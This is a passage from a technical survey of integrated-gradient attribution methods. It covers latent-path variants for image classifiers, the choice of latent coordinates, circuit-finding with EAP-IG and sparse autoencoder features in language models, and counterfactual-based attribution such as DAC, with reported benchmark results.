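Guided IG puts off moving the pixels with the largest gradients. Kim and colleagues apply the same rule to the entries of a code in Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, or MA-GIG. With their settings, the algorithm takes 200 steps:

1. Encode the baseline and the input, and start at the baseline's code.
2. Decode the current code and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. Pass it back through the decoder to get the gradient for each entry of the code.
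3. Select the 5% of entries with the smallest gradients, ignoring sign.
4. Move the selected entries a fixed fraction of the way from their current values to the input's values, and leave the others where they are.
5. Repeat from step 2 until only the final step remains, then set every entry to the input's value.
6. Put the real baseline at the start of the series of decoded images and the real input at the end. For each pixel, add up its gradient times its change from one image to the next.

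The gradients with respect to the latent code only determine the path. The attributions come from the pixel gradients, so the problem with $c(x_1 - x_3)$ applies here too.

If the autoencoder reproduced every realistic image exactly and produced no other images, the whole path would lie on the data manifold. Kim and colleagues prove their results under this assumption, but they say that real decoders only encourage images to be plausible.

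Unlike Guided IG, the published MA-GIG algorithm does not exclude entries that have already reached their final values, so these can keep taking up places in the selected 5%. An entry whose gradient never ranks that low stays at its baseline value until the last step, which moves it to its final value in one jump. For that entry, MA-GIG uses a single gradient times a large change, the approximation that IG was meant to replace.

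The reported class probabilities are consistent with a late jump. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, the probability of the predicted class averaged 0.051 over the path, and 0.027 for Guided IG, so it must have stayed near zero for most of the way. Kim and colleagues see this as an advantage, because most of the credit then comes from images in which the object is fully formed. But it also leaves few steps for measuring most of the change in score.

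A large completeness gap would show the problem. With 200 steps, MA-GIG's gap was 9.8% smaller than Guided IG's on ImageNet, 33.0% smaller on pets and 30.9% smaller on flowers. The paper doesn't give the size of either gap, so both could still be large.

### Reconstruction error

Encoding an image and decoding it rarely returns the same image. The difference, called the reconstruction error, can change the classifier's score. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a logit of 6 and its reconstruction 4.5, while the baseline and its reconstruction both get −2. The attributions on the decoded path add up to 6.5, although the logits of the photograph and the baseline differ by 8. The remaining 1.5 comes from details that the autoencoder lost.

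If the same generator produced the baseline, as with an edited face, there is no error at that end of the path as long as the method keeps the code it decoded the baseline from. There can still be an error at the other end, where the original photograph is.

Dravid and colleagues explain a reconstruction of the scan instead of the scan itself. Their search for a code requires the classifier to give both images the same output, so the attributions can still add up to the right total. But the classifier can give the two images the same score for different reasons, and reconstructions of heavily zoomed-in scans lost many details. Zaher and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training the classifier on reconstructions. This works for a new classifier but doesn't help explain an existing one.

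Jha and colleagues keep the real images and join each to its reconstruction with a straight segment. The attributions then add up to the original change in score, apart from numerical error. But the segments leave the generator's manifold, and the gradients there may be unreliable. MA-GIG's endpoint correction serves the same purpose but takes only one step at each end, so its final step combines the reconstruction error with any remaining change in the latent code.

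Keeping the segments separate is more informative. Running the classifier two more times, once on each reconstruction, shows how much of the change in score lies outside the decoded path. In the example above, that part is 1.5 out of 8. If it were 6 out of 8, the decoded path would explain very little about the photograph.

### Does the latent path improve the ranking of pixels?

Kim and colleagues tested MA-GIG on photographs from ImageNet, from a dataset of 37 pet breeds and from a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, using three classifiers for each dataset. The methods below all started from a baseline of zeros, except IG², which constructs its own. The table shows DiffID, which here equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

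| Images and classifier | IG | Enhanced IG | Manifold IG | Guided IG | IG² | MA-GIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.349 | 0.363 | 0.382 | 0.464 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.344 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.427 | 0.431 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.254 | 0.222 | 0.346 |
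| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.082 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.182 | 0.271 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.304 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV1 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.277 | 0.257 | 0.328 |

MA-GIG comes first in eight of the nine rows. More surprisingly, the other two latent methods usually do worse than ordinary IG. Enhanced IG is slightly worse in every row, and Manifold IG is worse in eight. Decoding the path improved the ranking only when Kim and colleagues also let the classifier's gradients guide the path.

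These numbers are not a fair test of geodesics, because Kim and colleagues gave Manifold IG only 2 rounds of adjustment, while Zaher and colleagues allowed up to 300. With so few rounds, the route may have stayed close to the straight latent path. Even with 2 rounds, Manifold IG took about 47 seconds per image, compared with 5 for MA-GIG, 2 for Guided IG and 1 for IG.

On a larger set of 5,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, MA-GIG scored 0.267, Guided IG 0.253 and IG 0.154, so Guided IG achieved most of the improvement over IG without a generator. On the deletion part of the score alone, where lower is better, Guided IG scored 0.068 and MA-GIG 0.076. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that Grad-CAM and methods that optimise a mask directly beat MA-GIG at insertion on ImageNet.

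They checked separately whether the images on the path look more realistic. On ImageNet, the average perceptual distance between the path's images and the input was 0.475 for MA-GIG and 0.665 for Guided IG. This measure favours any path that comes to resemble the input early, so it is only indirect evidence of realism. They also compared each image's internal features in the classifier with those of real photographs, which is a more direct check. About 57% of MA-GIG's images fell within the range of the real ones, against 40% for Guided IG, so the latent path helped but still left many images outside that range. The statistical distance from the average real photograph barely differed between the two methods, at 29.8 and 29.9.

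Changing the settings made little difference. Selecting 5%, 10% or 20% of the code's entries at each step gave similar scores, for example 0.447, 0.436 and 0.435 on pets with ResNet18. Moving between codes along an arc instead of a straight line raised some scores and lowered others.

The choice of decoder mattered more. Kim and colleagues took autoencoders from four image generators and compared their reconstruction errors with the DiffID of the resulting attributions, here for ImageNet and ResNet18:

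| Source of the autoencoder | Reconstruction error | DiffID |
|---|---|---|
| MAR | 0.00337 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.00353 | 0.254 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.00275 | 0.264 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.00247 | 0.233 |

The autoencoder with the smallest reconstruction error gave the worst attributions. A decoder can reproduce real photographs well and still produce poor images from codes that lie between those of real photographs, and a latent path consists mostly of such codes. MAR's autoencoder did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2's despite being trained on far less data. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained on ImageNet itself. For medical scans, a decoder trained on similar scans is therefore probably a better choice than a larger one trained on photographs from the web.

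## Attributing to latent coordinates and internal features instead of pixels

Glasses, wrinkles and narrowed eyes all change the pixels around the eyes. If those pixels get a large attribution, a heatmap shows which region affected the score but not which of the three changes caused it. Using a latent path doesn't fix this if the attributions are still to pixels. The alternative is to attribute the change in score to latent coordinates, the entries of the generator's code. If one coordinate adds and removes glasses, its attribution is the glasses' share of that change.

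To compute it, treat the generator and the classifier as a single function of the code, $f(G(z))$, and apply IG to that function. Between a baseline code $z'$ and a code $z$, coordinate $j$ gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (z_j - z'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial (f\circ G)}{\partial z_j}\bigl(z' + \alpha\,(z - z')\bigr)\,d\alpha .$$

At each point on the line, one backward pass through both networks gives the slopes for all the coordinates. The attributions add up to $f(G(z)) - f(G(z'))$, the same total as for pixel attributions along the straight latent path. The chain rule connects the two. The part of the change in score that coordinate $j$ causes through pixel $i$ is

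$$B_{ij} = (z_j - z'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial G_i}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha .$$

Summing these parts over all coordinates gives a pixel's attribution, and summing over all pixels gives a coordinate's attribution. The parts for a single coordinate form a heatmap of where in the image that coordinate affected the score.

Attributions to the code depend only on the scores of generated images, so adding $c(x_1 - x_3)$ to the score doesn't change them, although it could distort the pixel attributions on a latent path.

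Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, edit an image by encoding it and moving its code along the gradient of $f(G(z))$, step by step, until the score reaches a target. If we summed each coordinate's slope times its movement over these steps, no coordinate could get a negative attribution, because each movement is proportional to the slope and every product is therefore a positive multiple of a square. IG on the straight line between the same two codes can still give negative attributions.

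### StylEx

*Explaining in Style* (Lang et al., 2021) finds influential coordinates by changing them one at a time. Its system, StylEx, builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator in which single coordinates often control one visible attribute. An ordinary generator may leave out details that matter to the classifier, so the StylEx generator receives the classifier's output along with the latent code. Training also penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for an image and its reconstruction.

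To find the coordinates that raise the score for a class such as "cat", the search works as follows:

1. Take a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes.
2. For each image, shift each coordinate up and down separately, decode the result, and record the change in the logit for "cat".
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase, ignoring coordinates that raise the logit in both directions.
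4. Set aside the images on which this shift had a large effect, and repeat with the rest until there are enough coordinates or no images left.

For a classifier of perceived age, everyone in a user study described the top coordinate with the word "glasses". In another part of the study, participants watched two animations of one attribute changing, then picked which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Guessing would be right half the time. With StylEx's top six coordinates, participants were right 96% of the time for perceived gender, 98% for perceived age, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for healthy and sick leaves.

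Lang and colleagues also changed up to ten coordinates for each of 1,000 images and measured how often the classifier's decision flipped. They compared StylEx with the same search on a generator trained without the classifier, and with an earlier method by Wu and colleagues that picks the coordinates whose values differ most between labelled classes.

| Classifier | StylEx | StylEx search, ordinary generator | Wu and colleagues |
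|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

Training the generator with the classifier hardly matters for faces but matters a lot for leaves and retina scans, where the signs of disease are small. Without this training, the retina generator produced only healthy scans. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates is too few, and it took 40 to flip the classifier's decision on 94% of the images.

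The leaf results show that people can recognise a coordinate that has little effect on the classifier. Participants identified the coordinates from Wu and colleagues' method 91% of the time, almost as often as they identified StylEx's, but changing them flipped only 14.6% of the classifications.

The effects of changing coordinates one at a time may not add up to the total change in score. If the score is $z_1 z_2$ and both coordinates start at 0, raising either one alone has no effect, but raising both to 1 raises the score by 1, and IG attributes half of that to each. Lang and colleagues show a leaf for which three changes each barely affect the probability of "healthy" but together flip the decision. They note that each change had a significant effect on the logit, so the coordinates may not interact as they do in the product. The probability may instead have started where it changes little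 with the logit. To account for combinations, they use a second search that adds one coordinate at a time, choosing the one with the largest effect given those already changed.

### The answer depends on the coordinates

Suppose the score is $z_1$, and both coordinates of a two-number code $(z_1, z_2)$ rise from 0 to 1. The IG attributions are $(1, 0)$, because the score does not depend on $z_2$.

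We can also describe the same codes with the coordinates $a = z_1 + z_2$ and $b = z_2$. The images and the path between them stay the same. In the new coordinates, the score is $a - b$, and $a$ rises from 0 to 2 while $b$ rises from 0 to 1, so the attributions are $(2, -1)$. They still add up to 1, but $b$ gets −1 even though it always equals $z_2$, which does not affect the score.

This happens because a coordinate's slope measures the effect of changing it while the other coordinates stay fixed. Raising $z_2$ with $z_1$ fixed doesn't change the score. But raising $b$ with $a$ fixed lowers $z_1$, because the sum has to stay constant. The dummy property doesn't help, since $a - b$ depends on $b$.

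This effect can be arbitrarily large, because with $a = z_1 + kz_2$ and $b = z_2$ the attributions are $(1 + k,\ -k)$, and $k$ can be any number. Affine scale invariance covers only changes of units within each coordinate, not transformations that mix coordinates.

The choice of coordinates can also make the attributions uninformative. With $s = (z_1 + z_2)/2$ and $d = z_2 - z_1$, only $s$ changes along the path, so it receives the entire change in score. Likewise, if one coordinate pointed in the direction in which Sobieski and Biecek moved the code to edit the smile, it would receive the entire attribution, which wouldn't separate the mouth's contribution from the hair clip's.

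Pixels are a natural way to describe an image because each has a definite place in the picture and can be changed alone. One could still mix them in the same way, for instance by using sums and differences of neighbouring pixels. A code has no natural description of this kind. If a generator begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, different weights can undo any mixing of the coordinates, so two generators can produce exactly the same images from differently mixed codes.

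### What would justify one set of coordinates

The best reason to prefer certain coordinates is that each controls a single attribute that a person can recognise and change separately. StylEx's user study is evidence of this for its top coordinates, but most generators have entangled codes, where one coordinate affects several attributes. If a coordinate changes both the mouth and the hair clip, its attribution can't separate them. A heatmap of the coordinate's effects may help, although it has the same problems as pixel gradients.

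Researchers can also choose named attributes and train a network to control them. In *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models*, Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues (2022) explain a classifier that rates faces as attractive or unattractive. They trained a network to increase or decrease any combination of five attributes by shifting a face's code. Five attributes have only 32 combinations, few enough to compute exact Shapley values.

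For one face, the edit lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.12. The attributions were −0.34 for more baldness, −0.28 for less youth, −0.03 for less blond hair, −0.02 for less makeup and 0.07 for looking more male. They add up to the total drop of 0.61, apart from rounding.

These attributions assume that the network changes only the attributes it should. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) observed that changing one attribute with such a network also changed others. They regard this as a strength, because attributes occur together in real faces. But the Shapley paper, by largely the same group, lists avoiding changes that come from spurious correlations as future work. If making a face bald also makes it look older, baldness gets credit for some of the effect of age. That may be acceptable for estimating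 how a realistic bald version would score, but not for testing whether the classifier responds to baldness itself.

Goldwasser and Hooker train a separate predictor for each attribute, such as smiling or wearing lipstick, and apply it to both images. They define an attribute's importance as the change in its predictor's output divided by the attribute's range. The result is a difference map with attributes in place of pixels. It usefully summarizes what the edit changed, but it doesn't measure each attribute's effect on the classifier's score, so an attribute that changed as a side effect can rank as high as the one that moved the decision.

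### Attributing to a classifier's own activations

A classifier also turns an image into codes of its own. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it on. In 2018, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced a way to divide the change in score among these numbers in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. They kept IG's straight line between the two inputs and followed each hidden unit's activation $h_j$ along it. The unit's conductance is

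$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Conductance is the path integral attribution with hidden units in place of pixels. As the input moves in a straight line, the layer's activations usually follow a curve. By the chain rule, the conductances within a layer add up to the change in score if the input affects the score only through that layer. Adding conductances from several layers would count the same effects more than once, because later layers pass on what earlier ones computed.

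Another option is to draw a straight line between the layer's activations for the two inputs and apply IG to the rest of the network. The attributions again sum to the change in the classifier's output, but the activations along the line may be ones that no input produces.

Multiplying each unit's average gradient along the input line by the unit's total change in activation is a shortcut that repeats the error in LIG, so the results may not add up to the change in score.

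Implementation invariance doesn't apply to hidden units. Two networks can give every image the same score but have different hidden units, so attributions to those units describe how one particular network computes its score.

### Comparing two prompts

The same approach can explain why a language model continues two prompts differently. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". If the prompt has "key" instead of "keys", the order should reverse. The score is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is", and the second prompt is the baseline. Researchers usually call the first prompt "clean" and the second "corrupted".

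The word "cabinet" is the same in both prompts, so IG gives it zero attribution when the features are words. But its activations can differ, because the network combines each word with those before it. Attributing to activations can therefore show whether information about the subject passes through the position of "cabinet" on its way to the verb.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, studied such pairs with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The last two columns show the average scores, which are differences in logits for the first two tasks and in probability for the others.

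| Clean prompt | Change in the corrupted prompt | Clean score | Corrupted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave…" | A third name replaces the second "John" | 3.80 | 0.03 |
| "Tirana, the capital of" | Another capital replaces Tirana | 6.12 | −6.72 |
| "The keys on the cabinet" | "Key" replaces "keys" | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | 1701 replaces 1741 | 0.81 | −0.46 |

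As with images, the choice of baseline determines what the attributions explain. The third name removes the clue that Mary is the recipient, so the model scores Mary and John almost equally. A different capital makes the model score a different country higher, so the attributions have to account for both the drop in the original country's score and the rise in the new one's.

Activation patching tests a component directly by running the model on the clean prompt, replacing that component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, and measuring the change in score. Each component needs a separate run. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, so testing every connection takes a lot of compute.

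Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once by multiplying each activation's gradient on the clean prompt by the difference between its two values. It needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass. But multiplying gradient by change fails here for the same reason it failed on the saturating function. It underestimates a connection's effect when the loss is flat around the clean prompt, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, so IG is an obvious remedy.

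### Sparse autoencoder features

Before computing attributions, one has to decide which internal features should get them. Single neurons are hard to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites an activation vector $h$ as

$$h = \sum_i u_i\,v_i + b + \varepsilon .$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $u_i$ is how strongly it is present. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the sum of the $u_i$, so only a few features are active at a time.

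In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained such autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. Each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. Their reconstruction errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

To attribute a change in score to features, they draw a straight line between a layer's activations on the two prompts and average the gradient at ten points. Let $\bar g$ be this average gradient and $\Delta$ the difference between the two prompts. Feature $i$ gets

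$$\Delta u_i\,(\bar g\cdot v_i),$$

and the error gets $\bar g\cdot\Delta\varepsilon$. These add up to $\bar g\cdot\Delta h$, so the autoencoder doesn't alter the path or the total for the layer. It only determines how to divide that total. Giving the error its own attribution also shows how much of the effect the features leave unexplained, much as separate segments do for an image's reconstruction error.

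The formula also explains the puzzle with $a$ and $b$. In those coordinates, the code is $a\,(1, 0) + b\,(-1, 1)$. Although $b$ equals $z_2$, moving along its direction also lowers $z_1$, and the slope depends on the direction. Likewise, a sparse autoencoder feature may be active only on plural nouns while its direction also affects something else, so examples of when it is active are not enough to interpret its attribution.

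Marks and colleagues compared the ten-point average with the single gradient on 30 prompts. The single gradient was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where IG was much more accurate.

They then looked for circuits, small sets of components that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. To test a circuit, they set each component outside it to that component's average value and measured how much of the original score remained, a proportion called faithfulness. For choosing the right verb form, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

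The comparison favours the features, because an error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error terms from the main stream of activations between layers severely disrupted the model. The example circuit that Marks and colleagues interpret in detail has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

People found the features easier to understand than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave randomly chosen features an average rating of 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6. For the features and neurons that most affected a classifier of professions, the average ratings were 81.5 and 36.0. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, who may find such features easier to interpret than other people would.

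Marks and colleagues also ran a practical test with the profession classifier. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on either profession or gender. They then attributed its score to features, using a baseline of zero, and found a circuit of 67 features. After inspecting each one, they switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. The table shows the results on new biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

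| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The 55 neurons were chosen by their effect on gender predictions in balanced data, and they still did worse than the features, which were chosen without that data. This is good evidence that the attributions picked out features the classifier used. But the attributions only produced the list of candidates, and people decided which of these were irrelevant.

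### EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues attribute to the connections between a model's components instead of to features. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), improves on edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the clean and corrupted prompts after the model has turned their words into lists of numbers, called embeddings. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the attribution is

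$$(h_u - h'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v f\Bigl(e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')\Bigr),$$

where $h_u$ and $h'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the two prompts and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. With $m = 1$, this is EAP. The line between the embeddings passes through blends that don't correspond to any words, just as a cross-fade passes through images that no camera produces.

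Like LIG, EAP-IG keeps the total change in activation outside the average, so completeness can fail even with many steps. This matters less for finding the most important connections than for measuring each one's share of the score.

Marks and colleagues' version moves the activations in a straight line, which requires a separate set of runs for each layer. Hanna and colleagues' version moves all the layers at once by changing the embeddings, so the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of layers in the same way. In their tests, the two worked about equally well.

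To evaluate a circuit, Hanna and colleagues ran the model on clean prompts but gave every connection outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means the score stayed the same, and 0 means it fell to its value on the corrupted prompt. They wanted circuits with 1–2% of the connections and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. The gap in faithfulness was about 0.1 for small circuits on the task with years, and at least 0.2 on capitals. For verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections, because EAP missed the connection from the embeddings to the first layer's feed-forward block. But on the sentences about Mary and John, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while activation patching quickly exceeded 0.8. EAP-IG also did at least as well as EAP on the larger GPT-2 XL (1.5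 billion parameters).

EAP-IG doesn't consistently estimate the effects of activation patching more accurately than EAP, and EAP agrees better with activation patching on the ranking of all the connections. EAP-IG does better among roughly the top 50 connections, which have the most influence on whether a small circuit works.

Five integration steps were enough, and three worked almost as well. Hanna and colleagues suggest that a good ranking doesn't require an accurate integral, and that two similar prompts are closer together than a photograph and a black image.

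Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except verb agreement. Most of the improvement over EAP therefore seems to come from including a gradient away from the clean prompt, not from following the whole line. Averaging only two gradients can still give the wrong attribution. On the saturating function, it gives 2 between 0 and 4, although the score rises by only 1. It gives the correct attribution of 1 between 0 and 2 only because the kink is exactly halfway.

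With so few steps, the choice of points also affects the result. Hanna and colleagues include the clean prompt and leave out the corrupted one, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does the reverse. On the saturating function between 0 and 2, five points give 0.8 with the first rule and 1.2 with the second. Comparing the two rules is therefore a quick way to check whether five steps are enough.

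*Beyond Patching* points out that EAP and EAP-IG need aligned prompts, because they subtract activations position by position. Replacing "keys" with "key" keeps the prompts aligned, but the words in a rewritten sentence of a different length don't all have obvious counterparts in the original.

### How the methods rank in benchmarks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such methods on the same tasks. It covers sentences like the one about Mary and John, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

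For finding circuits, they measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which favours components that raise the score. The second is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better. This measures how closely the circuit matches the full model, so a method is penalised for leaving out components that lower the score. The second measure suits explaining a decision better, since evidence against the decision is part of the explanation.

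Attribution methods and methods that directly optimise which components to keep did best in this part of the benchmark. This supports using gradients to find important components, but it doesn't show that the attributions accurately measure each component's share of the score.

Another part of the benchmark compares ways of choosing features by testing whether changing a feature has the same effect as changing a particular variable in an explicit description of the task. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than neurons on this test. Distributed alignment search, which uses supervision to learn directions that match a variable chosen in advance, did best.

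This result doesn't contradict Marks and colleagues, who tested whether people understood the features and how many of them a circuit needed. A feature can be easy to understand without matching the variable that a researcher has in mind. But their finding about circuit size may not hold generally, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can be small too. When a researcher already suspects that a model relies on a specific variable, the evidence favors learning a direction for it. Sparse autoencoder features are more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the profession classifier, where inspecting 67 features was enough to find most of its reliance on gender.

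## Separating the edits that moved the decision from the rest

An attribution map for an edited face predicts which of its changes mattered to the classifier. One can test the prediction by applying only some of the changes to the original face and running the classifier again. If changing only the mouth switches the output from "smiling" to "not smiling", the change to the hair clip wasn't needed to switch it.

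### How an edit is made

Most editing methods minimise a sum of penalties. One penalises the old decision, and the others keep the result realistic and close to the original. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, use four. They encode the image $x$ as a code $z$ and search for a new code $z'$ that minimises

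$$\lambda_1 \max\bigl(0.55 - p(G(z')),\,0\bigr) + \lambda_2\,\|z - z'\| - \lambda_3 \log q(z') + \lambda_4\,\mathrm{LPIPS}\bigl(x, G(z')\bigr).$$

In the first term, $p$ is the classifier's probability for the new class. The term is zero once $p$ reaches 0.55, so the classifier has no further influence after the decision has safely flipped. The second term keeps the code close to where it started. In the third term, $q$ is a probability density, learned by a separate network, over codes of the new class, so the term penalizes unusual codes more. LPIPS compares two images by their features inside a neural network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels. The classifier, generator and density network stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts $z'$.

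For smiles, $\lambda_1$ is 1,000 and $\lambda_2$ is 1, so falling 0.1 short of the target probability is penalized as much as moving the code a distance of 100. With weights like these, the search nearly always flips the decision, so the flip rate is a poor measure of the edit's quality. Lenkiewicz and colleagues compared their method with two older ones on photographs of faces, and all three had a flip rate of 100%. But the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.21 for the new method and 0.95 for REVISE, one of the older ones.

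Other methods use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Schrodi, Farid and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the encoded photograph and then removes it, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards the new class. Steering with this gradient alone produced blurry and unrealistic images. The method therefore compares the gradient at each location with the direction the diffusion model itself would move to reach the new class, and sets the gradient to zero where the angle between the two is too large.

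The filter makes the edits more realistic, and Schrodi and colleagues report that the classifier under study still drives the changes. But the filter could hide the problem when a classifier has learned something odd. For example, if a smile classifier relies on a watermark, nothing would lead the diffusion model to associate watermarks with smiling, so the filter may discard the gradients that would have revealed the classifier's reliance on it.

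### Why irrelevant changes remain

Some of the changes are only reconstruction error. Comparing the edited image with a reconstruction of the original, instead of the original, removes most of them.

Features that are correlated in the generator's training data are harder to separate. The density $q$ is higher for images with features typical of the new class. If smiling people in the training photographs wore more makeup, adding makeup would lower the third penalty even if it had no effect on the classifier's output. The distance penalties discourage such changes, but an irrelevant change will remain whenever it lowers the third penalty by more than it raises the distance penalties.

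The classifier may also have too little influence on the edit. DVCE, an earlier diffusion method, steers the edit with both the classifier being explained and a second one trained to resist adversarial examples. Schrodi and colleagues ran DVCE with the second classifier alone and got images that look very similar. So when DVCE turns a tench into an eel, the result may mostly show what the second classifier recognises as an eel.

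### Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals

Eckstein and colleagues let the generator change too much and remove the excess afterwards. Their method, Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals (DAC), works as follows:

1. For each pair of classes, train a cycle-GAN, which learns to translate images of either class into the other and back. This training does not involve the classifier.
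2. Translate a real image $x_R$ of class $i$ into a counterfactual $x_C$ of class $j$. Discard the pair if the classifier gives $x_C$ a probability below 0.8 for class $j$.
3. Compute attributions for the difference between the two images.
4. Mark the pixels whose attributions exceed a threshold.
5. Copy the marked regions of the real image into the counterfactual, which gives a hybrid image $x_H$.
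6. Run the classifier on the hybrid, then repeat from step 4 with other thresholds.

Several attribution methods will do for step 3. The version with IG, called D-IG, gives pixel $k$

$$\text{D-IG}_k = (x_C - x_R)_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_k}\bigl(x_R + \alpha\,(x_C - x_R)\bigr)\,d\alpha ,$$

where $f_j$ is the probability of class $j$. This is ordinary IG with the real image as the baseline, so the attributions add up to the rise in that probability. Because the cycle-GAN is trained separately, it learns every way in which the two classes differ in the data, including differences that the classifier ignores. D-IG is the first step at which the classifier affects which changes count.

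If $m$ is 1 in the marked regions and 0 elsewhere, the hybrid and its score are

$$x_H = m \odot x_R + (1 - m)\odot x_C, \qquad \Delta f = f_i(x_H) - f_i(x_C),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The score measures how much of the original class's probability comes back when the marked regions return to their original state. To choose a single mask, Eckstein and colleagues minimise $|m| - \Delta f$, with $|m|$ the fraction of the image that the mask covers. A mask that covers 10% of the image and restores 0.80 of the probability gets −0.70. It beats one that covers 30% and restores 0.95, which gets −0.65.

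They also use hybrids to compare attribution methods. Lowering the threshold enlarges the mask until it covers the whole image. The DAC score is the area under the curve of $\Delta f$ against mask size, and it is close to 1 when a tiny region restores the original decision.

The tests used handwritten digits, two sets of artificial images and one set of biological images. In the first artificial set, Disc-A, the class depends on whether the number of triangles is odd or even. In the second, Disc-B, each image contains two of three shapes, and the class is the missing shape. The biological images are electron micrographs of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in a fruit fly's brain. A network can classify these images by which of six neurotransmitters the synapse releases, although human experts can't.

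| Images | D-IG | Grad-CAM, counterfactual version | Difference map | Ordinary IG | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Synapses | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Disc-A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Disc-B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

D-IG beats ordinary IG everywhere, but the comparison favors D-IG. Ordinary IG was computed without the counterfactual, so it can't exclude pixels that are already identical in the two images, and copying those pixels has no effect. The difference map is a fairer baseline because it uses the same pair of images but not the classifier. It matches D-IG on both artificial sets and does slightly better on digits.

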